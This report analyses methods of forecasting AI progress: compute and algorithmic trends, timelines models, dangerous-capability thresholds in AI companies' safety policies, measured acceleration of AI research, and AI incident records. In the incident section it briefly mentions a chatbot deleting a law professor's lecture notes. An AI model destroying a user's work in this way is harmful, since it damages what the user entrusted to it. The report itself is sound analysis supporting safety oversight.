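Some forecasters predict AI progress from its main input, computing power ("compute"). They extend the growth of compute, then estimate how capable a model trained with that much would be. Sarma and colleagues think compute trends have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. The link from compute to capability is much harder to check, since nobody will know how much compute a human-level AI needs until someone builds one.

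### Spending on the largest training runs

XPT participants forecast how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar calculated the yearly growth these forecasts implied and compared it with the trend figures in a 2023 model from Epoch AI.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
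| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91% |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |

The spending growth rates are not strictly comparable, because the participants' rates are averages over 26 years and Epoch AI's describe a recent trend. At 91% a year, a $60 million training run would cost $1.3 quadrillion after 26 years, more than ten times the size of the world economy. Someone could reasonably expect several years of fast growth and still forecast a low average rate to 2050.

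Even so, the participants seem to have expected far too little growth in the early years. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of Epoch AI's estimates, shows the cost of the most expensive training run growing about tenfold from GPT-4 in 2023 to July 2026. The cost roughly doubled every year, slightly faster than the top of Epoch AI's range. At 11% a year, the superforecasters' fastest rate, it would have risen by only 42%, to a seventh of the level in the chart. Epoch AI later estimated a longer trend of 2.4 times a year since 2016, which would have led to an 18-fold rise, less than twice the rise in the chart.

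Some participants explained their caution by noting that the cost of the largest runs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that developers were running out of text to train on. One team calculated that an older trend would have led to a $200 billion training run by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' entire budgets. The participants were right to reject that trend line, which was more than 3,000 times too high, but many replaced it with a forecast of almost no change just before spending rose sharply.

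The superforecasters would have been more accurate if they had averaged their forecast with Epoch AI's, and more accurate still if they had just used the trend. The middle of their range is about 9% growth a year, and the middle of Epoch AI's is about 60%. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale gives 32%, whereas actual growth was about 100%.

### Better algorithms

Developers also find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. The XPT question about this concerned ImageNet, a set of photographs that AI systems learn to classify. Training had become 44 times as efficient in seven years, growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Participants who simply extended that trend expected training to be 382 times as efficient by 2024 and 9,768 times as efficient by 2030.

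Progress on the most advanced AI models was much faster, at about threefold a year. The ImageNet trend line was too slow for those models because it measured progress on an easy task. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. For this input, the choice of data series mattered more than the choice between judgment and extrapolation. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who were asked only about ImageNet. Several of them noted that the public record of ImageNet efficiency had few data points and no recent submissions.

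### Growth in the supply of chips

Trend lines for compute can also be too high. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extending the 2023 pace from the end of that year to the middle of 2026 would have given an 88-fold rise in quarterly sales, but the actual rise was about tenfold. A short fitting window worked better for METR's time horizons in 2026 but would have worked badly for chips at the end of 2023. Metaculus users also tended to overestimate computing power.

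The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than chip sales. This can't continue indefinitely. If the world's total computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest training run's share of it doubles every year. At that rate, a share of 1% would reach 100% in less than seven years.

Longer training runs have contributed to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute would slow to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. Over four years, fivefold growth multiplies training compute by 625, 3.6-fold growth by about 170, and 2.5-fold growth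 by 39.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors", was the most influential attempt to turn compute into an arrival date. It estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The estimates of the compute required came from biology. Hadshar lists the anchors as the total computation over the course of evolution, the computation in a human lifetime, the computing power of the brain and the amount of information in the genome. Cotra gave each possibility a weight and compared the result with the growth of "effective compute":

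$$E=\text{dollars spent}\times\text{operations per dollar}\times\text{algorithmic efficiency}.$$

If effective compute starts at $E_0$ and grows by a constant factor $g$ each year, it reaches a requirement $R$ after

$$\frac{\log_{10}(R/E_0)}{\log_{10}g}\text{ years}.$$

Cotra's model was more detailed, but this formula shows which assumption mattered most. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times as many.

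| Yearly growth in effective compute | Arrival | Delay if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | about 2042 | 1.8 years |
| 10.7 times | about 2032 | 1 year |

Cotra's figures implied combined growth from compute and algorithms of about 3.6 times a year. In 2025, John Crox used Epoch AI's data to put the actual rate at 10.7 times, with 3.6 times from compute and 3.0 times from algorithms. Cotra had expected only 1.3 times from algorithms, and this underestimate accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The anchors drew more criticism than the growth figures because estimating the computation in all of evolution seemed strange, but a tenfold error in the requirement would have moved the date by only a year or two.

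Cotra's original median was 2050, and she revised it to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her approach gave 2043. With Crox's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress had the least research behind it of any part of the model. The estimate started from the ImageNet trend, in which efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Cotra then slowed the trend down, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow tests than they would on transformative AI. Without this adjustment, the date in the table would have been 2038 instead of 2042. The adjustment made the forecast worse, but 2038 is still several years later than the date that Crox's growth rate gives.

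A wider range of dates might have improved the model's forecast more than a better central estimate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it treated uncertain quantities such as algorithmic progress as single numbers. The model gave less than a 10% chance to arrival dates as early as the typical forecast of early 2026.

Cruder versions of the method had produced earlier dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that in about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s by comparing computers' operations per second with the brain's. Those forecasts now look better than Cotra's. But Hans Moravec used the same method to predict 2010, and later 2040, so the simple method was not reliable.

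### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in May 2023, replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws, which are formulas for how a language model's errors fall as training compute increases. It uses them to estimate how much compute a model would need before people could no longer tell its work from a human expert's. Much as in Cotra's model, spending, hardware and algorithms then determine when developers reach that amount.

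Hadshar ran the model with Epoch AI's trend figures and then with the XPT forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress.

| Source of the inputs | Median arrival | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trends | 2036 | 70% | 76% |
| XPT experts | 2052 | 49% | 65% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 53% |

Using the superforecasters' numbers instead of trend lines delayed the median by 29 years. Growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Both have since been much faster than the superforecasters predicted. Correcting those two numbers would move the median back towards 2036, but would not show that the model's compute requirement is right.

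When asked directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model produced 53% from their own inputs. The experts gave 16%, compared with 65% from the model. The question defined transformative AI as a jump of more than 15% in world economic output in a single year, and a forecaster could doubt that even very capable AI would cause that. Averaging 3.75% and 53% would hide this disagreement. An organiser would learn more by asking the forecasters which step of the model they rejected.

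The forecast also depends on the choice of model. With superforecaster inputs, Cotra's model gives a probability of 35% by 2070, 18 percentage points less than the Direct Approach does. Some of that gap may come from other inputs, but much of it probably comes from different assumptions about how much compute is enough.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released a more elaborate model, with 33 parameters, in December 2025. It sets the compute requirement by extending the trend in METR's time horizons instead of using estimates based on the brain or scaling laws. The model first forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. It then forecasts how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until the AI matches the best human researcher. At that point the AI counts as a "superhuman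 AI researcher" and can do all AI research without people. In the model, AI's own contributions speed up research, while limited compute for experiments and increasingly scarce ideas slow it down.

The forecast date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, got a date of 2029 for an automated coder with accelerating doublings and 2034 with a plain exponential. But a plain exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030, within about a year of the more complicated accelerating curve.

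An even cruder extrapolation served as a check. The leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Eli Lifland's median parameters gave a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, in December 2031. Revenue of $100 trillion and a superhuman coder are such different milestones that the match is partly a coincidence, but the added detail clearly did not produce a very different forecast.

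Both authors then adjusted the model's dates by judgment. Lifland moved the date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages. Kokotajlo added a year.

### Kwa's eight-parameter version

Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who had led the original time-horizon study, built a much simpler version in about 15 hours. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) describes software efficiency $S$, compute $C$, human labour $L$ and the share $f$ of AI research tasks that AI can do. Two equations connect them:

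$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta},\qquad \operatorname{logit}(f)=v\,\ln\frac{CS}{E_{50}}.$$

When AI has automated a share $f$ of tasks, people concentrate on the remaining $1-f$, so automating half of the work doubles the labour on the rest. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ measure how much extra labour and compute help, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. $E_{50}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and $v$ measures how quickly automation increases with AI's ability.

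Kwa removed or simplified most of the larger model's special features.

| What Kwa removed | Reason |
|---|---|
| Time horizons | Too poorly defined to show whether doublings are speeding up, which alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049 |
| Faster-than-exponential growth in ability | Caution |
| Complete automation | Caution; the larger model's curve for coding levels off at 105%, which seemed arbitrary |
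| Substitution between tasks | Caution; the effect was already weak |
| Delays from automated tasks | AI should do these so fast that only human work holds up research |
| Separate treatment of research taste | It needed about six more parameters, and early research taste is much like planning code |
| A limit on progress from compute alone | The balance of labour and compute changes too little to affect the result much |

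According to Kwa, only the last change makes the forecast earlier. Because the model doesn't treat research taste separately, it also can't predict how fast AI would improve after taking over research.

Kwa's median date for more than 99% automation was late 2032 (mid-2032 in another passage). A straight line on the log-odds scale gives a similar date. If compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, as Kwa assumed for early 2026, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and the log-odds of $f$ rise by the same amount every year. With the other numbers at the middle of Kwa's ranges, $f$ rises from 37.5% in January 2026 to 99% in about September 2031. Over this period, the feedback from automation and the slowdown from harder problems nearly cancel out.

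The result is still uncertain, because varying $v$ alone across Kwa's range moves the straight-line date from the end of 2028 to the spring of 2034. Kwa describes the parameters as educated guesses, taken partly from other timelines models, so the similar dates from the two models are weak evidence that either is right. Averaging them would count some of the same guesses twice. Kwa also saw no practical way to test the model on earlier years, because AI did so little research before 2025.

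### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

In June 2025, titotal published a critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. The original model started from METR's time horizons and added faster-than-exponential growth and a speed-up from AI's own research. titotal argued that many different curves fit the past data equally well, that there was too little reason to favour the accelerating one, and that the model gave implausible results for past years. titotal concluded that people should not base major life decisions on the model.

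The authors accepted some of this criticism. They paid titotal $500 and fixed an error in how the model calculated AI's contribution to research. That fix delayed the model's median by about nine months. In total, the corrections prompted by titotal's critique and another by Peter Johnson, plus a few of the authors' own, moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

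They disagreed that accelerating growth was unjustified. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that no exponential reaches infinity in finite time. This is a good argument that the curve must eventually bend upwards if such an AI is possible. It does not show that the bend will come within the next few years, which a forecast for 2027 requires.

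The modellers mainly argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That may be true, but a plain trend line is also an alternative to intuition, and neither side showed that the model's extra structure made it predict better than a trend line. The extra structure also made errors harder to notice. Someone extending a line by hand would probably notice a mistake that moved the forecast by more than two years.

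Early results were closer to the scenario than its critics might have expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. At the 65% pace, the events the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Slowing the original scenario by a fixed percentage is a simple baseline, and it gave earlier dates than the rebuilt model of December 2025.

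### The updates of 2026

The model's dates soon moved earlier again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four months and lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one year.

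The date forecast by a plain exponential with the same numbers moves about two years earlier. Starting from the 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in February 2026 and counting 2,000 working hours in a year, the old values give August 2031 and the new values give the summer of 2029. About six months of that change comes from the lower requirement, which was a judgment prompted by one impressive model, Claude Opus 4.6.

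The larger revision came in November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI itself was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. The forecasters all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecasters also compared several simple extrapolations with the full model.

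| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in research taste, straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up in software research per point on Epoch AI's capability scale | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of AI's help, exponential | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

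The simple methods allow for little or no further acceleration from automation, which is partly why most of their dates are later. Several also depend on information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

METR's finding was very unlikely under the full model. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. The February 2027 date therefore comes from a small minority of simulations with unusual parameter values. If the model was wrong for a reason other than its parameter values, such as a missing cause of faster progress, those simulations are a poor guide to what happens next. Requiring them also to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the forecast later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

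Kwa's model had allowed for even less. When AI can do a fraction $f$ of research tasks, it multiplies the speed of software research by $(1/(1-f))^{\alpha}$. With every parameter at the middle of its range, AI can do about 56% of research tasks in November 2026 and speeds up software research by a factor of about 1.2. A factor of 1.7 requires nearly all the relevant parameters to be at the fast end of their ranges, which is very unlikely under Kwa's distributions. Kwa's caution made the model easier to defend as a late estimate, but it gave too little probability to unexpectedly fast progress, the kind of surprise that matters most for safety.

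METR's estimate is uncertain, however. The low end of its range is an overall speed-up of 1.3. If AI is responsible for about 80% of that, as METR guessed, then AI contributes a factor of a little over 1.2, almost exactly what the middle of Kwa's ranges implies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also warned that when growth is accelerating, small changes in the rate can move a date a lot, so another year of measurements could shift these forecasts by years again.

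## Forecasting dangerous-capability thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set dangerous-capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its thresholds in words, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, or the ability to automate large-scale research. The date when a model will reach a threshold is harder to forecast than a benchmark score.

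### A measured ability and a company's decision

A company decides whether its model has crossed a threshold by running tests and interpreting the results, so the answer can't be looked up like a benchmark score. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle the matter, so forecasters have no target score to extend a trend line to. The judgment also gets harder near the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

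It helps to forecast the ability and the decision separately. If $A$ means that a model reaches the required ability before the deadline, then

$$P(\text{report})=P(A)\,P(\text{report}\mid A)+P(\text{not }A)\,P(\text{report}\mid \text{not }A).$$

Suppose a trend line gives an 80% chance of $A$, that a model crosses the threshold by the deadline. Suppose also that the company has a 70% chance of declaring the crossing in time if $A$ happens, and a 10% chance of declaring a weaker model over the threshold as a precaution if it doesn't. The overall probability of a declaration by the deadline is then 58% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1). If the company is slower or more reluctant, and the 70% becomes 40%, the overall probability falls to 34% even though the trend line is unchanged.

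Definitions also change while a question is open. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In the 14 months to May 2026, at least four revisions changed the wording of a threshold. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) asked when Anthropic would report levels 4 and 5 in AI research. The only two forecasters put them in August 2027 and February 2028. Anthropic has since replaced the two levels with a single threshold, so it is unclear how to resolve the question.

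In a similar Metaculus question, *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), 42 forecasters expected OpenAI to report a "High" level of AI self-improvement in April 2029. OpenAI introduced that category only in April 2025, and the forecast assumes it will still exist four years later.

### OpenAI's risk levels in 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest survey, whose benchmark forecasts had mixed success, also forecast whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels by the end of 2025. These levels described models before OpenAI added safeguards. Epoch AI lists the forecasts and results.

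| Area of risk | Change | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | none |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so that question was never answered. By then, OpenAI's Deep Research and o3-mini had already reached the medium levels for cybersecurity and autonomy.

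The Brier scores below are this report's own calculation. The last column leaves out the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

| Forecast | All three questions | Cybersecurity and autonomy only |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| No change | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median averaged with no change | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Across the three questions, the median forecast did about as well as a coin flip, and averaging it with a no-change forecast more than doubled its error. The no-change forecast got the worst possible score because every level went up.

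Three questions are far too few to judge either the respondents or the rule. If the medians had been exactly right and the outcomes independent, all three questions would still have resolved yes about 12% of the time. The outcomes were probably not independent, since all three concerned one company's models in one year. The three results would be an equally unreliable base rate. The rule of succession turns three yeses out of three into an 80% chance that the next such question resolves yes, but the next level is more demanding.

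The median forecast easily beats a constant forecast of 50% only if the chemical and biological question is excluded. That question was also nearly left unresolved. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that it would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI's new framework tracked those risks differently. Epoch AI later resolved it as yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original definition.

The respondents erred partly because of how OpenAI had defined the high level. A model could reach it by helping an expert develop a novel threat, or by giving meaningfully better help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that novel threats would be hard for a model. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but the respondents gave too little weight to the second route, which was enough on its own. An organiser could have caught this by asking for a separate probability for each route.

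A trend line would have been hard to apply to these questions. Scores on OpenAI's hacking test rose from 23% for o1 to 58% for o3 and 70% for Deep Research, but the framework did not set the medium level at any particular score. OpenAI's statements were probably more useful. In its safety report on Deep Research, published after the survey had closed, OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to cross the high threshold soon.

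Other forecasters were no more confident. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024), a copy of the chemical and biological question, had a community prediction of 40% from nine people. Another copy on Metaculus was at 10%, perhaps because the new framework made a yes resolution seem unlikely regardless of what the models could do.

### Forecasts of a virology test

A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked its panel about test results rather than company decisions. The panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

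The panel estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The panel's forecast was therefore at least five years too late, a larger error than any the LEAP experts made on mathematics or programming benchmarks.

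The two risk estimates show how unlikely an early match must have seemed. Write $q$ for the chance of a match by early 2026, the date used in the question, and $x$ for the risk without one. A consistent forecaster's overall estimate is then

$$0.3\%=q\times1.5\%+(1-q)\,x.$$

Since $x$ cannot be negative, $q$ is at most 20%. If $x$ is 0.2%, $q$ is about 8%. These figures are approximate because medians across a panel may not fit together as exactly as one person's answers. Once o3 matched the best team, the panel's answers implied a risk five times its headline figure. A better forecast of the test score could have changed the risk estimate far more than a long discussion of whether the baseline risk was 0.3% or 0.4%.

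Unlike a no-change forecast, a trend line could have helped, but the test was new and had no published past results to extend. The organisers could have produced some by running older models on the test before the survey. In an invented example, the best models of two successive years score 15% and 30%, and the best team scores 45%. A straight line through the models' scores on the log-odds scale reaches the team's score about nine months after the second result. For models to take five years to match the team, progress would have to slow to about a seventh of its previous pace. A panel shown that calculation would have needed a reason to forecast such a slowdown.

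Averaging the two forecasts would have corrected only part of the error. The midpoint between an expert date of 2031 and a trend date of late 2025 is in 2028, still about three years late.

A model can match experts on a test without making an epidemic more likely, so a trend line on test scores can't show how much the risk has changed. The institute later asked forecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation, on whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skills, the risk would only double.

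Experts in the study also estimated the effect of safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a difficult laboratory task, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. With protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of orders for genetic material, the median estimate fell to 0.4%. If those estimates are roughly right, the harm from forecasting a threshold too late comes mostly from the time spent without such measures.

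### Thresholds defined against past progress

For AI research, Anthropic's policy makes a trend part of the definition. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses if progress speeds up dramatically, which Anthropic defines by two conditions:

- The company observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the baseline rate. The baseline is the rate it would otherwise expect, or the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, whichever is higher.
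- Automation of research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continued progress would probably bring even more acceleration.

The policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, which multiplies effective compute by 9. At double that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 81 in a year, because two years of growth would happen in one.

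Doubling progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so doubling labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4. In the policy's example, overall progress would then be only about 1.2 times as fast. To double the pace of overall progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, which would take about nine times as much labour. After readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean either, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant doubling progress.

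METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best available measurement of this ratio. Over eleven weeks, its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which compare growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

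| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR settled on an overall factor of about two. It suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

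The choice of baseline affects the answer as much as the recent data. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, referred to progress between 2018 and 2024. Top scores on Epoch AI's index began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024, just before METR's baseline period starts. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, their progress since October 2025 has been nearly four times as fast as before 2024.

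The baseline is also supposed to exclude significant help from AI, but researchers were already using AI in 2025. If AI had sped up progress by 10% during METR's baseline period, 1.9 times the measured rate would be 2.1 times the rate without AI, just over the threshold. The company has to estimate the rate without AI because nobody can observe it directly.

The requirement about causes is easier to meet because the policy only requires AI to account for a substantial part of the doubling. If AI alone had to double the rate, the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attributed to it would fall short.

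### Testing for a break in the trend

Comparing the current rate with a baseline amounts to testing for a break in a trend. Anthropic's policy requires this comparison but doesn't specify a benchmark, a fitting window, a statistical test, or how certain the company must be that the ratio is above two.

METR estimates that progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the error is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, this is strong evidence that progress has sped up, but it implies only a little more than a one-in-three chance that the pace has more than doubled. Anthropic has therefore not crossed the threshold if 95% confidence is required, but it has if any serious chance is enough. The alternative analyses give estimates as low as 1.1, which makes a doubling even less certain.

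Waiting for better data would not help much. If new models arrive at a steady rate, doubling the period cuts the error in the slope by a factor of about 2.8. But after another year at the same pace, METR's interval would still be about 1.7 to 2.1, even if the baseline were known exactly. That interval includes a doubling of speed, and at that speed the year would have brought two years' worth of progress.

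The words "observes or expects" can avoid this problem, because they allow a company to cross the threshold on the basis of a forecast. Suppose the company measures a ratio of 1.97. A no-change forecast leaves the ratio just below the threshold of two, while a forecast with almost any upward trend puts it above. The choice between the two forecasts would then determine whether the policy's strictest safeguards apply.

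*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

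Anthropic's staff look for a change in the rate of progress when preparing its reports, but outsiders can't repeat the test because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence to avoid helping competitors. Some of the evidence comes from surveys asking staff how much AI helps them. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the February report, METR recommended larger samples, better framing and more detailed answer options for these surveys. It also asked for other evidence that could give earlier warning.

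Reviewers disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In November Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. The published figures make Cotra's conclusion reasonable but far from certain. The word "expects" supports that conclusion, since few people who had measured such a large acceleration would expect it to stop just short of a doubling.

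### Rules on forecasting

Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover the evidence on models' abilities, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, plans for monitoring the risks, and whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold. The policy does not require a date or probability for crossing the next threshold, and it does not specify a forecasting method.

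An earlier version relied more directly on prediction, calling for a safety buffer so that evaluations would still give warning if models were scaled up sixfold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions, and that it had used observations and rough predictions instead. The company thought this posed little risk while abilities improved smoothly, and that it might need quantitative predictions later. If the buffer is measured in effective compute, ninefold yearly growth would use it up in about ten months, or five if progress were twice as fast.

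The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, define tiers of risk and must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They must also justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

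The code lets companies choose how to make their estimates, which may be ranges of dates or probability distributions and may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts. It also mentions forecasts of general trends, such as computing power and algorithmic efficiency, as a possible source of information about risk. It does not require companies to compare their estimates with a trend line or to score them afterwards. A company could do both with little effort by recording its own date, the date from a trend line and the definition in force at the time. If the definition later changed, the company could still score both forecasts against the original wording.

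## Rates of AI incidents and events that have never happened

Safety planning also depends on how often AI systems cause harm. The natural baseline forecast of next year's incident count is last year's count. For the worst events that count is zero, and simple rules then give widely different forecasts.

### What the incident records count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors check each case before adding it. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". Under the database's *Editorial and Research Guide*, later coverage of the same event usually counts as another report, not another incident. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

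The yearly total is a poor measure of the risks from AI agents and cybersecurity because it combines many kinds of harm. Of the 148 incidents that editors added from May to July 2026, about half concerned scams, political manipulation, sexual imagery or other misuse of synthetic media, and only 11 concerned AI agents or cybersecurity (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

The OECD runs a much larger record, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software collects news stories and AI models sort them. The monitor covers "incidents", which have caused harm, and "hazards", which could plausibly lead to harm. Monthly incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326 a month, or about 3,900 a year. The combined total of incidents and hazards rose from about 18,935 in mid-November 2026 to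 about 19,660 on the OECD page in early December.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has broad categories. Its incidents for November include job cuts at the airline Qantas and a chatbot's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. Its hazards for that month include a German official's prediction of job losses over the next 15 years.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, created an official record of critical safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models must report these incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Members of the public can report them too, under the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, and the office will publish only an anonymised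 yearly summary. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so there is no official yearly total to forecast from yet.

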